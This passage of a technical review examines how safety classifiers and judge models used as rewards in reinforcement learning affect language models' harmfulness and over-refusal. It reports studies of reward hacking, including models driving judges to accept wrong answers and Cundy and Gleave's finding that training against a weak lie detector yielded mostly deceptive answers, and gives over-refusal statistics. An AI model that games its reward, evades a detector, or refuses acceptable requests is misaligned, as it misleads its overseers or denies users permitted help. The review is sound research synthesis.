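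It's doubtful how far these results apply to safety classifiers, because the reward models judged whether a story was good or an image matched its description, which is more like judging helpfulness than recognising harm. If the results apply to safety training at all, they probably apply most to the part of a hybrid reward that measures helpfulness. In that case, Meta's combination of a small safety model and a large helpfulness model would be a sensible way to divide computing resources.

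### When the trained model is the larger one

The collapse of Ball and Haupt's smallest model suggests that over-refusal depends partly on the capacity of the model being trained. Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a comparison at a much larger scale. Reflection trained a separate model for safety, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a judge. It then distilled this safety teacher into the final model, Beam, by training Beam to imitate the teacher's predictions.

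In early versions, Reflection increased the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the training data or method. The larger teacher's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms. Its success rate on harmful requests, which counts both refusing and redirecting the user, fell by 3.1%.

If Reflection used the same judge for both teachers, the judge's capacity relative to the teacher's fell by a factor of five from the smaller teacher to the larger, while over-refusals nearly halved. If the judge had to keep pace with the model it trains, over-refusals should have risen. A larger model is probably better at telling harmful requests from ones that only look harmful, which would help it apply the judge's scores more selectively.

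Reflection doesn't give the underlying rates for this comparison, and it used a preliminary version of its benchmark. The small loss on harmful requests also means that the difference between the teachers may be at least partly due to the larger one being at a more permissive point on the trade-off curve.

Helpfulness still fell when the trained model was large. When Reflection trained the teacher for the released version of Beam, reinforcement learning improved the teacher's handling of harmful requests by a relative 8.3% but reduced its compliance with harmless ones by a relative 10.5%. The training mix had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may have contributed. Distillation later reversed most of the loss in compliance and about half of the safety gain.

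### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation test whether a strong model can learn from a weak one without copying its mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2023. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), they trained strong models such as GPT-4 on labels from much weaker ones, such as a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors.

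*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a typical design to study harmlessness. It splits a set of comparisons between harmful and harmless answers into three parts of 4,000 each. The weak model trains on human labels for the first part and then labels the second, and the strong model trains on those labels. Both models are tested on the third part.

Researchers express the result as the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. One theory is that the strong model can outperform the weak one when the weak model's mistakes don't follow a pattern that the strong model can easily learn, so it can't reproduce them.

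That offers some hope for small safety classifiers, but a strong model can also learn the wrong labels a weaker one gives it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found this on math problems. Removing the wrong labels didn't fully solve the problem, because it also lowered the quality of the remaining questions and left the model weaker on hard ones.

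In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for a related failure in two datasets of safety and helpfulness preferences. They counted the cases in which the strong model confidently preferred the wrong answer although the weak model was nearly undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", but the measure doesn't involve intent to deceive. These cases were most common where the strong model's confidence varied most. This is a reason to be careful about converting a classifier's borderline scores into yes-or-no rewards, because a strong model can learn a confident mistake from an uncertain supervisor.

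Reinforcement learning with a classifier is a harder test of weak supervision than the one Burns and colleagues set, in which strong models learned from labels that a weak model had already produced. During reinforcement learning, the trained model can also exploit the classifier's mistakes, and a more capable model may be better at finding them. Outperforming a weak supervisor on fixed labels is therefore only weak evidence that a small classifier can safely train a much larger model.

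### The cost of scoring every answer

Developers have a reason not to just use the largest classifier available, because larger classifiers take more compute to run. The classifier must score every sampled answer, so the compute it uses grows with the length of training.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. Reading or generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and a training update takes about six. For a trained model with $N$ parameters and a classifier with $C$ parameters that reads each answer once, scoring adds

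$$\frac{2C}{2N + 6N} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{C}{N}$$

to the cost of generating the answers and training on them. A relative capacity of 0.11 adds about 3%, a relative capacity of 1 adds 25%, and a relative capacity of 10 adds 250%. The estimate leaves out the prompt and the classifier's instructions, which can be longer than the answer. In mixture-of-experts models such as Beam, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

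The classifier's share of the compute is larger when training discards most of the answers. Meta sampled four answers to each prompt and trained only on the best one. Generating four answers and updating on one takes about $14N$ operations per token of answer length, and scoring all four takes $8C$. The 8-billion-parameter safety model added about 7% on the prompts it scored, whereas a 70-billion-parameter one would have added about 57%. The run occupied 256 high-end GPUs for one to two days, so using the smaller model saved considerable compute.

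Operation counts don't translate directly into time, because a classifier can read a whole answer at once, while the trained model has to generate it token by token. In Reflection's largest reinforcement learning run, the machines that ran models rather than updating them accounted for about 80% of the job's resources. If most of that went to generating answers, having a modest classifier read each answer once would have added little to the total.

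A large scorer can still slow training compared with a much smaller one. *WoVR* (2026) compared a small image network with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model for scoring a simulated robot's progress. With the larger model, collecting training data took about three times as long. The robot learned faster at first but ended up performing about equally well, so the researchers used the small network.

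The scoring method can affect how much compute a classifier uses more than its parameter count does. If a grader checks OpenAI's 21 propositions in separate passes, it reads each answer 21 times. Judges that write out their reasoning need compute to generate that text, and sampling several verdicts per answer multiplies the amount. Raychev and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 reasoned verdicts made their judges only modestly more accurate, so they used a single verdict in training.

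Using a large classifier only for difficult cases might take less compute. Ball and Haupt mention a deployed filter in which a first classifier handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a second. The same arrangement could supply a training reward, although nobody seems to have published a test of it. It would not help with answers that the small classifier confidently misjudges, because those would never reach the large one.

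## What prolonged optimisation does to a classifier's errors

Reinforcement learning changes the trained model's answers, so a classifier's error rates change during training even though its weights stay the same. A classifier that misses 16% of bad answers at the start can miss nearly half of them a hundred steps later.

### Why accuracy on fixed data isn't enough

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this change on school mathematics problems. Wang trained small Qwen models with GRPO and rewarded them using another language model's estimate of whether each answer was correct. This judge model saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked the wrong answers it accepted during training.

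The table shows the results for a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Judge (parameters) | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
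| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

Every judge missed far more wrong answers after training. With the smallest Qwen judge, the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. With the largest Qwen judge, accuracy stayed at 33%. Even a reward based on the correct answers did not clearly improve this small model, so the judges' errors explain the declines but may not explain the lack of improvement.

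Small differences between the judges grew large during training. The two larger Qwen judges started with AUCs only 0.04 apart, but one ended up accepting 86% of wrong answers and the other 47%. The larger judge in each family also did better than the smaller one. Across families, though, a judge's size relative to the trained model was a poor predictor of its errors. Three judges were about 15 or 16 times the size of the trained model, and they ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

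Wang also tested whether the judge's size advantage over the trained model matters more than its accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 6.3 times the size of the model it trained, while the 7-billion-parameter judge trained a larger model and was 4.9 times its size. Misses rose sooner and further with the 3-billion judge, despite its greater size advantage. That counts against the idea that size advantage decides the outcome, but Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and trained model, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The experiment also used a single task, no KL penalty and judges not fine-tuned for grading.

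Reward models for general answer quality show the same gap between benchmark performance and performance in training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, that did about equally well on benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with the smaller judge kept improving, while the performance of the model trained with the larger judge collapsed.

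The length of training can change which judge looks better. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a fine-tuned reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 83.2% of fixed pairs, compared with 60.0% for the same model before fine-tuning. Stories by the model trained with the more accurate judge peaked at a rating of 803, but by step 460 the rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 for stories by the model trained with the less accurate judge at the same step.

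*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient. One reason is that benchmarks usually count every wrong ranking equally, although some do no damage in training, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out. For example, a safety classifier does little harm by ranking two almost equally good refusals in the wrong order, but ranking a refusal above a good answer encourages over-refusal. Weighting errors by the damage they do usually predicted training results better than counting them equally, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

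### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the best-known description of how a reward fails over a long run, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the large one.

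They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection changes which answers come out without changing any weights. The resulting KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

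In both formulas, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain rises to a peak and then falls, and can end up below zero. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't see when the gain peaks.

In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. In best-of-n selection, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and $b$ again fell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 1 for two reward models and that $b$ is 0.5 for the small one and 0.4 for the large one. Reinforcement learning then gives these gains:

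| KL divergence | Gain with the small reward model | Gain with the large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 55 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 148 | −3.05 | 0 |

The small and large reward models look identical after a very short run. At a divergence of 55, the small one has lost its entire gain, while the large one still has most of its gain. A comparison of classifiers that stops early could therefore miss most of the benefit of a larger one.

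Gao and colleagues attribute the shape to two sources of error. Noise in the scores slows improvement, because training partly selects answers that scored well by chance, but under simple assumptions true quality still rises. The decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. The lower $b$ of larger reward models suggests that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

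More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons resist optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data. This may be true only of closely related models, because the judges in *R-Align* and Wang's experiment came from different families or had different training, and some with similar accuracy led to quite different results.

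Raising the KL penalty didn't improve the highest true reward achievable at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds for safety training, a KL penalty can limit the damage from a weak classifier but can't make the classifier's scores more useful.

When Gao and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the larger model didn't overoptimise more. It gained less from training because it started from a higher level, but the KL divergence at which true reward peaked and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward were almost the same for both. This is encouraging for developers who want to train a large model with a small classifier, but it rests on only two sizes of trained model. The researchers also say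 that the curves may not hold for models capable of actively manipulating the reward model, which theirs were not.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for DPO and two related methods. A model with 1 billion parameters got worse almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to overoptimisation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because in DPO the trained model's own probabilities serve as the reward, so a larger trained model is also a larger scorer.

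All these curves describe overall answer quality. Nobody seems to have fitted them separately to harmlessness and over-refusal, so they don't show which would get worse first with a weak safety classifier.

### How much optimisation the training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how the achievable gain depends on the reward model's training data. They find that it grows roughly as

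$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the developer allows.

The formula comes from treating training as a choice among answers of varying quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows as the square root of $\log N$. A budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. The data also limit the choice, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no true gain and risks overoptimisation.

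The limit from data rises slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40%. In theory, the limit holds however large the reward model is and however the developer builds it, but the theory assumes that the quality of one answer carries no information about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise to answers they haven't seen, and larger ones may generalise better, so the theory may leave out the main advantage of size.

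Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reference. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, and still about 95% when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding of diminishing returns. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, so the formula remains untested for reinforcement learning, in which a language model is trained against the reward model.

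### Where a safety classifier's misses go during training

The most detailed evidence on safety classifiers comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Their main classifier, Jev, gives a probability that an answer is harmful. They tracked how the classifier's errors changed but didn't vary its size.

A judgement counts as confident if Jev gives at least 93% probability to either "harmful" or "not harmful". A confident miss is a harmful answer that Jev confidently passes. In the test before training, Jev made 30 confident misses, or 11.2% of the harmful answers, and raised no confident false alarms. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each shared about half of these misses, so replacing Jev with either of them, or adding one as a second opinion, would not have fixed many of these errors. An updated version of Jev still had 29 confident misses and no confident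 false alarms.

Lee and colleagues compared six rewards, which differed mainly in how they scored answers to harmful prompts:

| Reward | Score for an answer to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm |
| Yes/no | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Delegation | Jev's probability if it is confident, otherwise a yes/no verdict from GPT-4o mini |
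| GPT-4o mini only | GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict on every answer |
| Probability plus helpfulness | Jev's probability, with a helpfulness score added on all other prompts |
| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm |

On other prompts, every reward penalised refusals. The researchers ran each setup twice, but they tested the yes/no and WildGuard rewards only on Llama.

Two measures track confident misses. The amount of passed harm is the percentage of confident misses among all answers to harmful prompts. The share is the percentage of confident misses among only the harmful answers. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, classified which answers were harmful. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for four of the Llama runs.

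| Reward | Harmful answers | Amount of passed harm | Share of harm passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

In the first run with the probability reward, about 103 of every 1,000 answers to harmful prompts were harmful at first, and Jev confidently passed 15 of them. Later, 30 were harmful and Jev confidently passed 5. Both numbers fell, but the harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so confident misses made up a larger share of what remained. Because harm of every kind decreased, the larger share is not in itself evidence that the model was exploiting Jev's errors.

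The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, including those with a helpfulness score or different training settings. The fall was statistically significant in seven runs. The share rose in nine of the 11. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge of which answers were harmful, the amount fell in 10 of the 11.

The yes/no reward did worse with the same classifier. The amount of passed harm rose significantly in both Llama runs, even though the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A developer who checked only HarmBench would probably have missed the increase.

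One likely reason is that a yes/no reward discards most of Jev's information. An answer with a 49% probability of harm gets the same reward as one with 1%, so training doesn't favour the safer answer. With the yes/no reward, all eight answers to a harmful prompt got the same reward in 92% of cases, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. How a developer uses a classifier's scores can therefore matter as much as which classifier they choose.

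The measured amounts of harmful content that the classifier passed are probably too high, because the human labels suggest that Qwen3Guard overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

In other settings, misses can do much more damage. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) rewarded undetected lies more than honest answers. Training with GRPO led to mostly deceptive answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. With DPO, which explores less because it learns from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

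### What happened to helpfulness

Jev's confident errors were all misses, the opposite of the false alarms that make a model refuse acceptable prompts. A harmful answer that Jev confidently passes earns almost the full reward, so training has little reason to remove it. This kind of weakness costs harmlessness, and one might expect helpfulness to survive. It often didn't, as the final results of both runs show:

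| Trained model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Delegation | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| GPT-4o mini only | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
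| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| WildGuard | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
| Qwen before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Delegation | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% | 13.3%, 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini only | 17.0%, 19.7% | 19.2%, 15.5% | 17.8%, 25.6% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

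With the probability reward, Llama refused fewer acceptable prompts than before, but Qwen refused more. Qwen's refusals on XSTest rose from 8.4% to 10.0% in one run and to 20.8% in the other. The classifier and reward were the same for both models, so the effect on over-refusal must depend partly on the model being trained.

Confident false alarms probably don't explain Qwen's refusals, because Jev raised none in the offline test and its harm score applied only to answers to harmful prompts. Qwen learned to refuse those prompts and probably began refusing acceptable ones that looked similar. A classifier's uncertain scores can also favour refusals, and Jev's may have contributed. If a harmless and useful reply to a harmful prompt gets a 40% probability of harm, it earns 0.6, while a plain refusal earns close to 1.

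The low win rates have a simpler cause: the rewards without a helpfulness score did nothing to preserve the quality of ordinary answers. Under the probability reward, Llama's average AlpacaEval answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. Lee and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints from Llama runs with this reward, including runs with other training settings, and all of them lost to the original model.

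Longer training sometimes made results worse. In one WildGuard run, Llama's win rate fell from 56.6% after 100 steps to 40.3% after 300, while HarmBench attack success fell from 38.3% to 4.0%. In one run with Jev's probability, attack success rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. The last checkpoint isn't always the best, so a developer who tests only that one may misjudge the classifier.

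### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to a stronger judge saves compute but leaves the confident misses in place. Lee and colleagues measured how many remained as they sent more answers on:

| Answers sent to the stronger judge | Harmful answers confidently missed |
|---|---|
| 19.4% | 11.2% (30 of 267) |
| 30% | 5.6% (15 of 267) |
| 63% | 1.9% (5 of 267) |

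The last row uses a confidence threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.93. On the test set of 1,609 answers, this avoids 25 confident misses but sends about 700 more answers to the stronger judge. That judge then does most of the judging, and much of the saving disappears.

Even then, the stronger judge may make the same mistakes. In the human-labelled sample, Jev had confidently passed 10 answers that were labelled harmful in the end. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, much newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both caught only the same one. The sample is very small, and people disagreed about these answers, but it gives little reason to expect a more capable judge to catch such errors.

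Stronger judges did better on the cases where Jev was uncertain. The sample contained 40 such cases, 9 harmful and 31 harmless. GPT-4o mini flagged 7 of the harmful answers but also 18 of the harmless ones, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 8 of the harmful answers and 8 of the harmless ones, for a J of about 0.63.

On Llama, delegation raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 49.7% and 39.3%, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when Jev's probability was the only harm score, without clearly improving safety. A possible explanation is that GPT-4o mini's false alarms made the model refuse more, while Jev's misses let some harmful answers persist. The Qwen runs were too inconsistent to confirm this. With delegation, one refused 74.3% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and the other refused only 17.7% but ended up almost as vulnerable to HarmBench attacks as before training.

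Lee and colleagues recommend using language-model judges only to monitor training, not to supply part of the reward. That may be too cautious for better judges. They tried only GPT-4o mini in training, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than half as many false alarms on the uncertain cases.

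## Reward formulas that reduce the cost of a weak classifier

Training with the same safety classifier can produce a model that refuses nearly everything or one that rarely refuses, depending on the formula that converts the classifier's outputs into a reward. Changing the formula takes far fewer resources than training a better classifier, so it's useful to know how much the formula can make up for a weak classifier.

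### One guard model and two rewards

The clearest comparison comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with a Qwen3Guard model that also has 4 billion parameters, a relative capacity of 1. It did this with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reasoning and the answer are both safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

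The reasoning is the text that Qwen3-4B can write before it answers, in what the team calls thinking mode. A "controversial" label counted as not safe. The hybrid reward used a helpfulness score $w$ from a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, w) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, w) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

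However helpful it is, an unsafe answer can't earn more than −10, and a refusal can't earn more than −5.

All the training prompts were harmful requests, some of them disguised as jailbreaks. The team sampled eight answers to each and dropped the prompts where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. These are the results without thinking mode:

| | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
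|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

Thinking mode gave the same pattern, with refusal rates of 95.2% for the guard-only reward and 6.2% for the hybrid one.

This refusal rate doesn't show whether the hybrid reward reduced over-refusal, because only 210 of the 2,210 test prompts were benign. If the rate covers all 2,210, the hybrid model refused about 117 prompts, which could include anywhere from none to more than half of the benign ones.

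The hybrid model refused at most 6% of the harmful prompts, yet both judges rated most of its answers safe. It must therefore usually have responded without either refusing or complying, perhaps by explaining the risks or offering a harmless alternative. The reward encourages this because it penalises refusals even when the request is harmful. A developer whose content policy calls for a plain refusal would need a different formula.

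Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe, seven times WildGuard's 1.9%. The two judges differed by only 0.3 percentage points on the guard-only model, which refused almost everything. Refusals are easier to judge than partial answers to harmful requests. Compared with the guard-only reward, the hybrid reward raised the share of unsafe answers by somewhere between 2 and 13 percentage points.

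The hybrid model also scored somewhat lower on other tests. In thinking mode, its score on GPQA's science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, while the guard-only model scored 53.1%. Differences of this size on a small test may be noise.

The experiment provides less evidence about weak classifiers than the table might suggest. With only harmful prompts in training and no reward for helpfulness, refusing everything would have earned the top score even from a perfect classifier. Ball and Haupt's larger models, which also trained on ordinary instructions, kept their helpfulness under a guard-only reward. The hybrid reward added both a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty, and the Qwen team didn't report a run with only one of them, so it's unclear which had the larger effect.

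### Why the hybrid reward tolerates more false alarms

The two-action model from earlier shows how the hybrid formula could protect helpfulness. The weak classifier has a false-alarm rate of 30% and a catch rate of 75%. If a full answer has a helpfulness score of 0, answering an acceptable prompt earns an average reward of −3, and answering a harmful one earns −7.5. A refusal earns −5, so the model does best by answering the acceptable prompt and refusing the harmful one. With the earlier penalty of 10, the same classifier made the model refuse both.

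The protection depends on the scale of the helpfulness score. With a false-alarm rate $f$ and a catch rate $t$, the hybrid reward favours the right behaviour on both kinds of prompt if

$$f < \frac{w+5}{w+10} < t.$$

At $w = 0$ the middle term is 0.5, which suits the weak classifier. If the helpfulness model scores typical answers at −4, the middle term drops to 0.17 and refusing acceptable prompts earns more reward. If it scores them at 20, the term rises to 0.83 and answering harmful prompts earns more reward. The caps of −5 and −10 therefore can't simply be copied to a different helpfulness model.

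The refusal penalty also adds a second set of errors, because it relies on Qwen3Guard's refusal labels. On one benchmark, about one in six of the answers that the 4-billion-parameter version labelled as refusals were not refusals. A cautious but useful answer mislabelled as a refusal loses its helpfulness score and gets a reward of at most −5.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI's safe-completions method, which Yuan and colleagues describe, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

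$$r = h \times s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe violation and a value in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ credits both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

Credit for indirect help can make the model safer as well as more useful. Suppose the classifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a full answer has helpfulness $h_a$, and a refusal, which always passes, has helpfulness $h_r$. The model does best to answer acceptable prompts and refuse harmful ones if

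$$1 - t < \frac{h_r}{h_a} < 1 - f.$$

For the weak classifier, the ratio of the refusal's score to the full answer's score must lie between 0.25 and 0.70. If a full answer scores 0.9 and a curt refusal 0.1, the ratio is only 0.11, and a harmful answer earns more on average than the refusal (0.225 against 0.1). A refusal that offers good alternatives might score 0.4, which raises the ratio to 0.44 and makes refusing the better choice. The width of the range again equals Youden's J. For the strong classifier from the earlier example, the range is 0.05 to 0.98, so even the curt refusal scores high enough.

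OpenAI tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one with safe-completions and one with the older refusal training. On requests with clearly malicious intent, the safe-completion model's safe answers were more helpful by over one point on the four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model was about half a point more helpful and equally safe. Outside reviewers who compared the two models on requests about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The automated grader, however, scored the safe-completion model slightly lower on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

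It is unclear how much of this comes from the formula, because OpenAI also changed the supervised examples used before reinforcement learning to show direct answers, safe partial answers, and refusals with redirection. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run that changed only the reward.

The product's lowest value is 0, so instructions for a serious crime get the same reward as a harmless but useless answer. A developer who considers the instructions far worse could use a penalty formula instead and increase the penalty.

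### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets the penalty for harm during training. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model is trained on two kinds of label: which of two answers is safer, and whether each answer is safe on its own (*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). The second kind sets the zero point of the cost scale, so that unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones below.

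Training then maximises the average helpfulness reward $R$ while keeping the average cost $C$ at or below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as the average of

$$R - \lambda\,(C - d).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the penalty, and it changes during training. It rises when the recent average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update as

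$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ is the recent average cost relative to the limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a cost 0.5 above the limit raises the multiplier to about 1.05. Working with the logarithm keeps it positive.

*BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and a cost model then scored Alpaca's answers to adversarial prompts as less harmful. Some of that improvement may come from answers that exploit the cost model's errors.

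With the adaptive multiplier, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but choosing the limit is just as hard if the classifier is weak. Suppose half the prompts are acceptable and half are harmful, and the developer allows flags on 5% of responses. Even if the model refuses every harmful prompt, the weak classifier flags 15% of its responses because of false alarms. The multiplier therefore keeps rising until the model answers only a third of the acceptable prompts. The strong classifier wrongly flags only 1% of responses, so the model can also answer about 8% of the harmful prompts before it reaches the limit. The 5% limit is too strict for the weak classifier and too loose for the strong one, and the developer can only correct it by measuring false alarms.

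A limit on the average cost also lets very safe answers offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF replaces this limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Neither would correct the scores of a cost model that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

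### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

A developer can also keep the classifier away from acceptable prompts altogether. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. For an answer to a harmful prompt, the reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2},$$

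where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service and the StrongREJECT judge. For an answer to a harmless prompt, the reward was a helpfulness score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers kept both rewards on the same scale so that neither would drown out the other.

With this arrangement, a false alarm on an acceptable prompt can't affect training, because the safety classifier never scores the answer. In the two-action model, $f$ drops out for every correctly labeled prompt. Safety rewards rose during training, and helpfulness rewards on the harmless prompts rose slightly, which the researchers take as a sign that the models avoided over-refusal. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, so the rise in helpfulness rewards is evidence about the kind of prompt the models trained on. The researchers were studying whether safety training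 survives later fine-tuning, and they didn't compare separate rewards with a single reward for all prompts.

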